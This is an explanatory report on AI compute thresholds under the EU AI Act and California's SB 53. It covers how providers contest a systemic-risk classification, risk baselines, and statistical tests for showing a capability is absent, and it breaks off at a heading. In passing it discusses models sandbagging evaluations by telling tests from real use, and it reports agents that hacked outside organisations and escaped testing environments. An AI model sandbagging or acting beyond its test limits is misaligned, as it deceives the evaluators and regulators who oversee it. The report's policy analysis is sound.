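# Evidence that AI models above a compute threshold pose no elevated risk

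## Compute thresholds and the claim that they catch harmless models

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model's developer has extra legal duties. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps that an AI chip performs trillions of times a second. The two thresholds in use are 10^25 FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, in a California statute known as SB 53. Some models above a threshold may be no more dangerous than models below it. A developer may want to show this to free its model from the duties, or a regulator may want to show it to justify a higher threshold. Both would have to show that a dangerous ability is missing, which is harder than showing that one is present.

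Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about a year to reach 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation alone would cost roughly $7 million and $70 million respectively, based on rental prices they call optimistic.

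### The European and Californian lines

The EU AI Act's compute threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws automatically unless the affected party brings enough evidence against it. Under the current wording of *Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act on the same site, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Computation is only a sign of such capabilities, so the Act allows providers to contest the presumption.

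California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not depend on what the model can do, so a model proven harmless would still meet it. Such proof could, however, inform the yearly review of definitions that the state's Department of Technology must begin by January 1, 2027. The heaviest duties, including a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

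### Why lawmakers count computation

Lawmakers care about harm, but nobody can tell from a model's specifications how much harm it will do. Training compute has practical advantages as a substitute measure. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts, and that reducing it usually makes the model worse, which discourages evasion. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities. Outsiders such as cloud providers could in principle check the figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that regulators in practice rely on what developers report and have no independent technical means of verifying it.

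The case for compute thresholds depends on the link between training computation and risk, which is indirect. More training computation tends to lower a model's loss, its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, which tends to bring greater risk because a more capable model can help with more dangerous things and people rely on it more. Each of these links is loose. Risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself, which are unrelated to the training run. Heim and Koessler therefore call computation "a very crude proxy" and want to use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that computation should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

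Training computation has become a cruder proxy for a model's capability. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model probably built on it with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, though Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the original computation. o1-high also spends longer on each answer, so training does not explain the whole increase. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, causes a related problem because regulators typically count only the small model's training. Once a model is in use, software tools and longer running time can also make it more capable without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing regime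 bases its duties on training computation, and none on the computation used to run the model.

### Two ways for a line to be wrong

A rule is over-inclusive when it catches models that do not pose the risk it targets, and under-inclusive when it misses models that do. Any single threshold will probably do some of both because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains, most risks vary continuously and a threshold divides them at one point.

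Suppose a publisher trains a general model called Harbour with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, on newspapers and parliamentary records in forty languages, using an inefficient training method that is several years old. Harbour translates well and drafts decent letters, but it is poor at programming and chemistry and loses track of any task longer than a few steps. The European presumption applies to Harbour and, if this description is right, is mistaken in this case.

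Suppose a small company trains a model called Kestrel by distilling a much larger model and adding some reasoning training. Kestrel's training compute, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is below both thresholds, but it finds exploitable flaws in software about as well as the leading models. The European Commission could still designate it individually, since Article 51 allows that for models with equivalent capabilities. SB 53 has no such provision, and the legislature conceded in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

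Kestrel is invented, but real frontier models have also fallen below the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53's definition was written to follow the frontier, but it missed those models. This finding does not show whether each of them poses the kind of risk the law addresses.

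Raising the threshold exempts Harbour but also misses more models like Kestrel, and disputes over where to set it are largely about this tradeoff. How much over-inclusion matters also depends on the duties imposed. If they are mostly testing and reporting, the burden of wrongly including Harbour is roughly the burden of testing it. Without those tests, nobody would have good grounds for calling Harbour harmless, so exempting it before testing would remove the duty that produces the evidence for the exemption.

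### No elevated risk compared with what?

The claim that a model poses no elevated risk has no meaning without a specified baseline. Specialists call the difference from a baseline marginal risk, and the total amount of risk absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on their absolute probability. At least four baselines could apply to a model above a compute threshold.

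One baseline for judging whether a model poses elevated risk is a world with no AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with this baseline, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment to estimate how likely a harm would be without language models. This works tolerably where incidents are common. It is much less informative for biological attacks because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes, the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era is effectively zero.

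Experimenters more often use internet search as the baseline, giving one group a model and a browser and another group only a browser. SB 53 uses a similar baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer in California can therefore point to a textbook or website that already contains what its model told someone, but not to a rival's chatbot.

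The most lenient baseline for judging a new model's added risk is usually the models already available. This comparison is reasonable up to a point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and modify it, adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' safety policies refer in some way to competitors' models. But this baseline moves with every release. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that each model may look incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial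 Intelligence* (2025) adds that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can effectively recall published parameters. An open-weight release therefore raises the baseline permanently.

The last candidate for comparison is the set of models below the threshold, which seems the most relevant for an argument about the threshold itself. If Harbour is no more dangerous than models that carry no extra duties, the law is treating like cases differently. But if Kestrel is one of those models, Harbour could be very dangerous and still be no more dangerous than models below the threshold. The finding would then support a lower threshold as readily as an exemption.

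The choice of comparison matters a great deal. Suppose 40% of volunteers complete a difficult task with a new model's help, and experimenters have also measured how volunteers do with each alternative.

| Baseline | Success on the baseline | Success with the new model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, reference books only | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Internet search | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
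| Best model already available | 38% | 40% | 2 points |
| Best model below the line | 22% | 40% | 18 points |

A developer could truthfully report the two-point difference and say that the model adds almost nothing to what is already available, while a regulator could truthfully say that it doubles the success rate of people with a search engine. Small differences could also add up to the drift that worries Alaga and Chen. If ten releases in a row were each two points better than the last, the success rate would rise from 20% to 40% without anyone reporting a gain of more than two points.

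The EU's definition fits none of these four baselines exactly. It compares a model with the most advanced models, so a model could go far beyond any search engine and still fall short of high-impact capabilities because the most advanced models had improved even more. Falling short in this way would be a good legal argument but weak evidence that the model is safe. Risk also depends on more than capability. Williams and colleagues observe that accidents, such as harmful health advice, are likely to grow with the number of users, and tests of a model's skill at dangerous tasks don't measure how many people will use it.

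### Clean tests, null results and inability arguments

Evidence that a model poses no elevated risk comes in three main kinds. One is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do or help with a task that could cause severe harm. The result is clean if the model stays below the level of concern. These evaluations are comparatively quick to run, but their tasks are proxies for the real harm, so someone has to argue that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one.

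An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes a 2024 RAND study in which plans for biological attacks drawn up with the language models of the time were not significantly more viable than plans drawn up with the internet alone. A null result like this, which shows no statistically significant effect, can mean that the model gives no help or that the study had too few participants to detect the help it gave.

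An inability argument concludes that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. It is often part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. An inability argument usually relies on evaluations that found no dangerous capabilities, so weaknesses in those evaluations also weaken the argument.

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance, for instance with better prompts, software tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do. This gap can be large. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. California's threshold is only ten times the European one, so a careless test could understate a model's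 capabilities by more than the equivalent of that tenfold difference.

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, can get the same score as a model that lacks the ability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that leading models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which makes the possibility of sandbagging harder to dismiss.

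### What a failed search is worth

All three kinds of evidence rest on someone having looked for a danger and not found it. That result is evidence that the danger is absent only to the extent that the search would have found it if it were there. For example, a glance around a living room would almost certainly reveal a piano but could easily miss an earring.

If 500 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, a test that detects it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm will flag 450 of them and miss 50. The 500 harmless models also pass, so 50 of the 550 models that pass are dangerous. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 50% to about 9%.

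A test that catches the capability only 30% of the time flags 150 capable models and misses 350, so 350 of the 850 clean results (41%) are wrong. Both developers can publish the sentence "our model passed", even though the result removes most of the doubt about one model and hardly any about the other.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. With *p* for the probability of the capability before the test and *d* for the chance that the test catches it when it is there, the probability after a clean result is

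*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

The starting probability matters a good deal. If only 100 of the 1,000 models had been dangerous, a clean result would leave a 1% chance of danger on the strong test and 7% on the weak one. The weak test would have lowered the chance only from 10% to 7%, so nearly all of the reassurance would come from the starting assumption. A large training run is itself a reason to start from a higher *p*, and an advocate of exemption who starts from a low one has assumed part of what the evidence was supposed to show.

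The detection rate, *d*, is often the harder number to estimate. Suppose a regulator thinks a test is equally likely to have a detection rate of 90% or 30%. The average chance of detection is then 60%, and from a starting point of 50%, a clean result leaves a 29% chance of danger, about three times the figure for a test known to have a 90% rate. In an uplift study, the counterpart of *d* is statistical power, the chance that a study of that size would show a significant effect if the model really gave a certain amount of help. Poor elicitation lowers *d*. Sandbagging also lowers it and is particularly hard to account for, because testers who measure their detection rate on models performing at full ability may learn little about the rate for a model that is underperforming on purpose.

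## Contesting a systemic-risk classification in the European Union

In the European Union, a provider that thinks its model is harmless despite exceeding the compute threshold can take its evidence to the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the procedure, and the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, issued in July 2025, explain how the Commission intends to apply it. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission confirms in its questions and answers on the guidelines that it will base enforcement on them, so they are the best guide to what an argument for exemption must contain.

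A provider can successfully contest the classification by showing that its model has fallen clearly behind the best ones, without proving it harmless in the ordinary sense. Falling behind is easier to measure than harmlessness and supports a weaker conclusion.

### From the training plan to the notification

When a model's training computation passes 10^25 FLOP, the presumption in Article 51(2) applies and the provider must notify the Commission without delay. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider has at most two weeks from the day the model passes this threshold, or from the day it becomes known that it will.

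The second date will often fall before the first. Companies plan large training runs and reserve computing resources in advance, so the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has to notify the Commission before the model is finished. If it is below, the provider has to keep counting during and after training, because further training by the same company counts as part of the same model. A model released after 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training would cross the threshold if it later received another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reasoning training.

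The notification must give the estimated computation to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it. Providers file it through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents. They submit any arguments against the classification at the same time, since Article 52(2) allows a provider to present them "with its notification".

This timing limits the evidence a publisher can offer. The publisher of Harbour, the invented translation model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training, will know from the training plan that the model will cross the threshold. If it wants to contest the presumption, it has to start arguing before there is anything to test, so at that stage it can offer only a forecast.

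### What the provider has to argue

Under Article 52(2), a provider contesting the classification must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, the model does not present systemic risks. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated and do not demonstrate the absence of systemic risks, so inconclusive evidence counts against the provider. In section 2.3.3 of its guidelines, the Commission likewise puts the burden of producing evidence on the provider and says it will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

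"Manifestly" sets a demanding standard, but it applies to a fairly narrow claim. The provider has to cast clear doubt on whether its model is among the most advanced. It does not have to show that the model fails at every dangerous task. A model that trails the leaders by a point or two would presumably not meet that standard, and one that loses badly on nearly every test might, though the boundary between them is unclear. The Commission's in-house research service convened outside experts to develop methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks (JRC, 2025). Their work informed the guidelines, but section 2.3.3 names no benchmarks or required margin. The Act leaves the choice of technical tools to later legislation by the Commission.

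Providers should submit whatever they know about the model's capabilities at the time of notification, including benchmark results. If the model is unfinished, they can forecast the results, for example with scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture and number of parameters, the size and curation of the training data, the training techniques, the tools the model will probably use and the amount of text it can process at once.

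Forecasts may work reasonably well for judging whether a model will be near the frontier overall. If Harbour's publisher trains three small versions with the same outdated method and all three do far worse than other companies' models of similar size, it has decent reason to expect the same of the large version. It has much less reason to be confident about any particular skill, which might improve faster than the average score.

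Actual results have a different weakness, which is that a provider seeking an exemption benefits from low benchmark scores, whereas developers usually work hard to get high ones. A careless test with poor prompts and no software tools would help the provider's case. The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the Act, requires serious efforts to elicit the capabilities of models in the systemic-risk class, but section 2.3.3 does not require the same for results in a rebuttal. The descriptive information is a partial check. If a provider reports modern training techniques, carefully selected data and many parameters, a very low score should make the Commission ask how the provider ran the test.

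The Commission will also consider how far the training computation exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold, will presumably need stronger evidence of weakness than Harbour, which is at three times the threshold. This is sensible, but a small excess is not strong evidence of weakness, since some of the frontier models that Kaplan described were trained with less than ten times the threshold computation.

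### Why falling behind is enough

High-impact capabilities are relative to the most advanced models, so the European Commission expects the level that qualifies to change as models improve. The Act also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A model without them therefore poses no systemic risk by definition, whatever else it can do.

Suppose a model becomes seriously useful to a cyberattacker once it scores 60 on some scale. In the first year the best models score 65, so a model that scores 63 is close to the frontier and probably carries the extra duties. Two years later the best models score 90. The provider of a new model that scores 70 then has a good case for exemption because the model is twenty points behind, even though it is more useful to an attacker than the earlier model that scored 63.

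The definition can also err in the other direction. If the best models scored only 40, none would be much use to the attacker, but a model at 40 would still count as having high-impact capabilities. Its provider could not argue that it lagged behind the best models and would have to find some other ground.

This arrangement has a reasonable defence. An attacker who can already use a model that scores 90 gains little from one that scores 70, so the weaker model adds little risk when measured against the lenient baseline of what is already available. The extra duties are also expensive, and a regulator with limited staff may prefer to concentrate on the models whose abilities are least understood, since new abilities tend to appear at the frontier first.

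The defence assumes, however, that the attacker can use the stronger model. Providers of frontier models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and many of their safeguards are meant to stop such attackers. The exempt model's provider does not have this duty. An attacker refused by the model scoring 90 may get what they need from the model scoring 70, particularly if its provider has published the parameters. The attacker cares about how much each model will help in practice, which benchmark scores do not measure.

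A successful rebuttal would be evidence that a model is harmless only if there were separate reasons to think that frontier models were not far above the dangerous level of capability.

The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may be mediocre by the end of 2026, even if its abilities have not changed. Article 52 contains no procedure for removing a model from the systemic-risk class because newer models have overtaken it, unless the Commission designated it individually. A provider could presumably still raise the point with the Commission, but the Act does not specify what would happen next.

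### Conceding the capabilities and denying the risk

A provider can also accept that its model matches the most advanced models but argue that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. The European Commission recognises this ground in its questions and answers. This is much harder to argue, because the provider can no longer rely on the definition of systemic risk and has to address the risks themselves.

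The Act defines a systemic risk as one that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. A provider that denied that its model posed any such risk would need separate arguments about biological misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and other risks, so one clean evaluation would not be enough.

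The European Commission also says in its guidelines that safeguards a provider has built or plans to build are not suitable grounds for exclusion, which rules out the argument developers would probably most like to use. A model with a filter that blocks dangerous questions still poses the risk, and the provider has to keep assessing and reducing it, although the filter can count towards the provider's duty to mitigate systemic risks.

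This seems right, because exempting a model for its safeguards could weaken the safeguards that justified the exemption. A company exempted because of an excellent filter would have no systemic-risk duty to maintain the filter, test it against new attacks or protect the model from thieves who could run it without one.

The line between a safeguard and a characteristic of the model is not always clear, though. Suppose a developer removes most of the material on dangerous pathogens from the training data, and the model ends up with very little information about them. This looks like a mitigation because the developer did it to reduce risk. But the result is a missing ability, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities. A provider could reasonably argue that a model without this information differs from one that contains it but does not disclose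 it. The provider would still have to show that the information was actually missing and that users could not easily restore it with further training or a search tool.

Section 2.3.3 gives no example of a frontier model that would qualify on this second ground. A model whose frontier-level abilities are all in a harmless field might qualify, but it might not be general enough to count as a general-purpose model. It is hard to think of a model that is broadly as capable as the best in the world but clearly incapable of serious harm.

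### While the Commission decides, and afterwards

Filing arguments does not suspend the duties. Suppose Harbour's publisher learns in March that Harbour will cross the threshold and notifies the Commission that month. Harbour crosses the threshold in June, and the Commission accepts the publisher's arguments in October. From June to October, the publisher must carry out all the duties that apply to a model with systemic risk, because the exemption takes effect only when the Commission informs the publisher of its decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision.

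This reduces the problem of exempting a model before anyone has tested it, because the publisher has to produce at least some of the evidence that would show whether its forecast was right. The problem would return if the Commission accepted the publisher's argument before training ended.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider has a right to respond and to see its file, subject to protection for business secrets. The final decision must include reasons, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. A rejection confirms that the model has belonged to the systemic-risk class since it met the condition. A provider that neglected its duties in the hope of winning would therefore already be in breach.

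When the European Commission accepts a provider's challenge, it requires the provider to notify it again if any fact on which it based the decision is going to change substantially, or if the information it relied on turns out to have been seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse the decision.

Such a change may require little computation. If Harbour's publisher added reasoning training like that in Epoch AI's example and the model's scores rose as sharply, it would have to notify again. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of one lifecycle, so the publisher could not claim that the improved Harbour was a new model.

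The position is less clear if another company improves the model. The European Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which for Harbour would be 10^25 FLOP. Reasoning training with a tenth of the original computation would use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the second company would normally have no provider's duties and nothing to notify. An exemption for an open-weight model therefore depends on an assumption about what others will do with it, and if that assumption is wrong, the Commission's main remedy is to designate the model itself.

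### Designation and the six-month wait

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The model has to match the leading ones in either capability or impact, so the Commission can designate a model like Kestrel, the invented small model that finds software flaws as well as the leading models do. A model that was exempted could therefore be designated later if it turns out to be more capable or influential than its provider claimed.

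The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act go beyond general benchmark scores. In guidance on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation, though it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. The Commission could therefore designate a model for its skill at long tasks with software tools, even if the model lags on question-and-answer tests.

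The Commission can also designate a model if the provider failed to notify the Commission as required. The provider may then face a fine, and its duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. Openly contesting the presumption is therefore a better option for the provider than not reporting a model above the threshold.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated for its equivalent capabilities or impact can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then, so presenting the old evidence better is not enough. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

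The requirement for new reasons probably favours arguments that compare a model with the frontier. Kestrel's abilities will not shrink in six months, but rival models may improve a great deal, and the resulting gap would be a new fact. A provider could also bring new test results, but it is less clear whether they would count as a reason that had "arisen since" the designation if they only revealed what was already true.

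### Lighter treatment under the Code of Practice

A provider whose model stays in the systemic-risk class may still be able to do less work on it. For what it calls "similarly safe or safer models", the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice reduces particular tasks, such as independent outside evaluation, but does not change the model's classification. The chapter applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's page about the Code.

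The provider must compare its new model with a "safe reference model" separately for each systemic risk. It must know the reference model well, which in practice usually means having built it, and must have no good reason to think that model's risk is unacceptable. The new model must perform no more than negligibly better than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The provider must also foresee no materially different way the harm could occur, and know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards likely to increase the risk.

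The Code's test is in one respect a better test of safety than the one for full exemption. It compares a provider's model with one whose risk the provider has grounds to consider acceptable, whereas the exemption test compares it with the frontier, which may itself be dangerous. The Code's test also accounts for ways that two models with the same scores could differ. Harbour might well pass the exemption test and fail the Code's, only because its publisher has never built an earlier model to serve as the reference.

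However, the comparison is only as reliable as the assessment of the reference model. If testers missed a dangerous ability in the reference model, the new model can have the same ability and still qualify. Negligible differences could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next. Measuring every model against the same original reference would prevent this.

### Enforcement since August 2026

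These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise providers for ignoring them until its enforcement powers began a year later. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication, lists powers to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

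The European Commission's power to obtain access is the most relevant to claims that a model is harmless, because the Commission then does not have to rely on the provider's own tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to a model's parameters, its source code and the machines that host it, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Providers must not leave technical constraints in place that materially impede the evaluation.

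Access on this scale matters for the elicitation gap because evaluators with the model's parameters can look for abilities that outsiders may miss when the finished product refuses their questions. The Commission may also require the provider to stop logging how evaluators use the model, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and prepare later models for them.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluations. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous twelve months. The provider can object to an expert, with reasons. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

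The regulation covers evaluations and the proceedings that may lead to fines. It sets no separate procedure for testing the claims in a request for exemption, so it is unclear whether the Commission would run its own evaluation before granting the request.

The Commission's AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent out requests for information. A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. According to the certification firm Nemko Digital, the Commission also asked what access companies give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's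 first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties.

The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to an AFP report quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

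None of this enforcement is known to have involved a provider that claimed its model was wrongly classified. After dealing with these incidents, though, the Commission may well want evidence about a model's autonomy before it accepts such a claim. The October investigation concerns things that agents did outside the limits of their tests, whereas a provider's benchmark results describe what a model can do when asked.

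### No public list and no known rebuttal

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early December 2026, no list appears to be public, and the Commission's page for Article 52 does not link to one. No decision accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments under Article 52(2) appears to be public either.

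There are several possible reasons. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission, and its AI Office had been holding technical discussions with providers for a year before enforcement began. Disagreements about classification could have been resolved in those discussions without a formal decision. Companies may also see little to gain from contesting the presumption, because a provider that does so must meet all the obligations while it waits and argue to the regulator that its expensive new model is well behind its competitors. The Commission may also have decided cases and kept them confidential.

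The lack of decisions leaves the standard largely untested. Nobody outside the Commission can say how many points a model must trail the leaders by, which benchmarks count, or how much weight a forecast carries. Harbour's publisher could get only a rough idea of its chances from what the Commission has published.

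## How many failed attempts show that a capability is absent

A developer can test its model directly for a particular dangerous skill instead of arguing about the model's distance from the frontier. Suppose Harbour's publisher asks the model 30 times to find an exploitable flaw in a piece of software, and it fails every time. These failures don't prove that the model lacks the skill. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail all 30 about 74% of the time, so the test's detection rate for such a model is only 26%.

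Statistics can show which success rates a run of failures rules out, provided that the trials are independent and the tester decided beforehand what counts as absence. Thirty failures in a row, for example, rule out a model that succeeds half the time, because such a model would have almost no chance of failing every trial.

### Assuming that the capability is present

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester rejects only if the data would be too surprising were it true. A test can never prove its null hypothesis, so if the tester makes the obvious choice and assumes that the model lacks the capability, the test can't prove that the capability is absent. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018) warn in *Seeking evidence of absence* that researchers often treat a failure to reject a null hypothesis as evidence that it is true.

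In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the starting assumption. The tester picks a safety threshold, *p*₀, assumes the model's true success rate is at least that high, and counts the successes, *k*, in *n* independent trials. The tester treats the capability as absent only if *k* or fewer successes would be unlikely at a rate of *p*₀, conventionally with a probability of 5% or less. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is harmless, as Article 52 of the AI Act does.

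No finite number of failures can show that a model's success rate is exactly zero, so "cannot" has to mean "succeeds less often than a threshold rate, *p*₀". The right value of *p*₀ depends on the danger. A rate of 1% might be tolerable if each attempt takes a skilled team a month, but not if a script can repeat the attempt all night.

Researchers often call a test underpowered if its statistical power is below 80%, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test is meant to show that a capability is absent or rare, so its power is the chance of showing this when it is true. With 30 trials and a threshold of 1%, the power is zero, because even 30 failures cannot rule out a 1% success rate.

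Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited negative evaluations were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The evidence was too thin to support those claims, although the models may still have lacked the capabilities.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

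*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the general formula, in which any error rate can replace 0.05. For more than about 30 trials, 3/*n* is a good approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 1% rate fails every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
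| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | less than 0.01% |

A tester needs 299 straight failures to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. That 1% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the actual rate could well be zero after 100 failures. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on how likely the capability seemed before the test, so it may not be 95%.

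The number of trials needed is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a threshold of 0.1% requires 2,995 trials. Of the eight widely used evaluation suites Kaur compares, seven have enough prompts for the 1% threshold, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small for 0.1%. Most of these suites measure how a model responds to harmful requests, so a model that gives no harmful answers may have refused to help rather than been unable to.

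If the model succeeds once, the number of trials needed to conclude that its success rate is below 1% rises to 473, and the tester can say only that the model rarely does the task.

A safe model can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true success rate is 0.1%, it has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 trials, so a rule that allows no successes has only 74% power. Planning for 473 trials and allowing one success raises the power to 92%, but requires 174 more trials.

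Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of trials needed with a sequential test, which updates a running score after every trial. Each failure moves the score slightly towards absence, and each success moves it a long way back. They report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. With the usual approximate stopping points for a 5% error rate and 80% power at a true rate of 0.1%, the tester could stop after 307 straight failures instead of running all 473 trials. The tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the record looks good will clear too many dangerous models.

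### Testing for ten capabilities

A developer usually wants to rule out several dangerous capabilities. If a model has ten, each with a success rate of exactly 1%, and the ten tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one capability will go undetected in its 299 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi cover the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten tests, the permitted rate for each falls from 5% to 0.5%, which requires 528 straight failures per capability, or 5,280 in all. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, which accounts for how strong the results are relative to one another and is generally less strict.

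Whether a developer needs a correction depends on what it claims. If it publishes a separate claim of absence for each capability that passes, it needs the correction to keep the chance of any false claim below 5%. If it claims only that all ten are absent, and drops that claim if any test fails, 299 trials per capability are enough. That claim can be false only if a capability that is present passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

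### A clean record on Gemini 1.0

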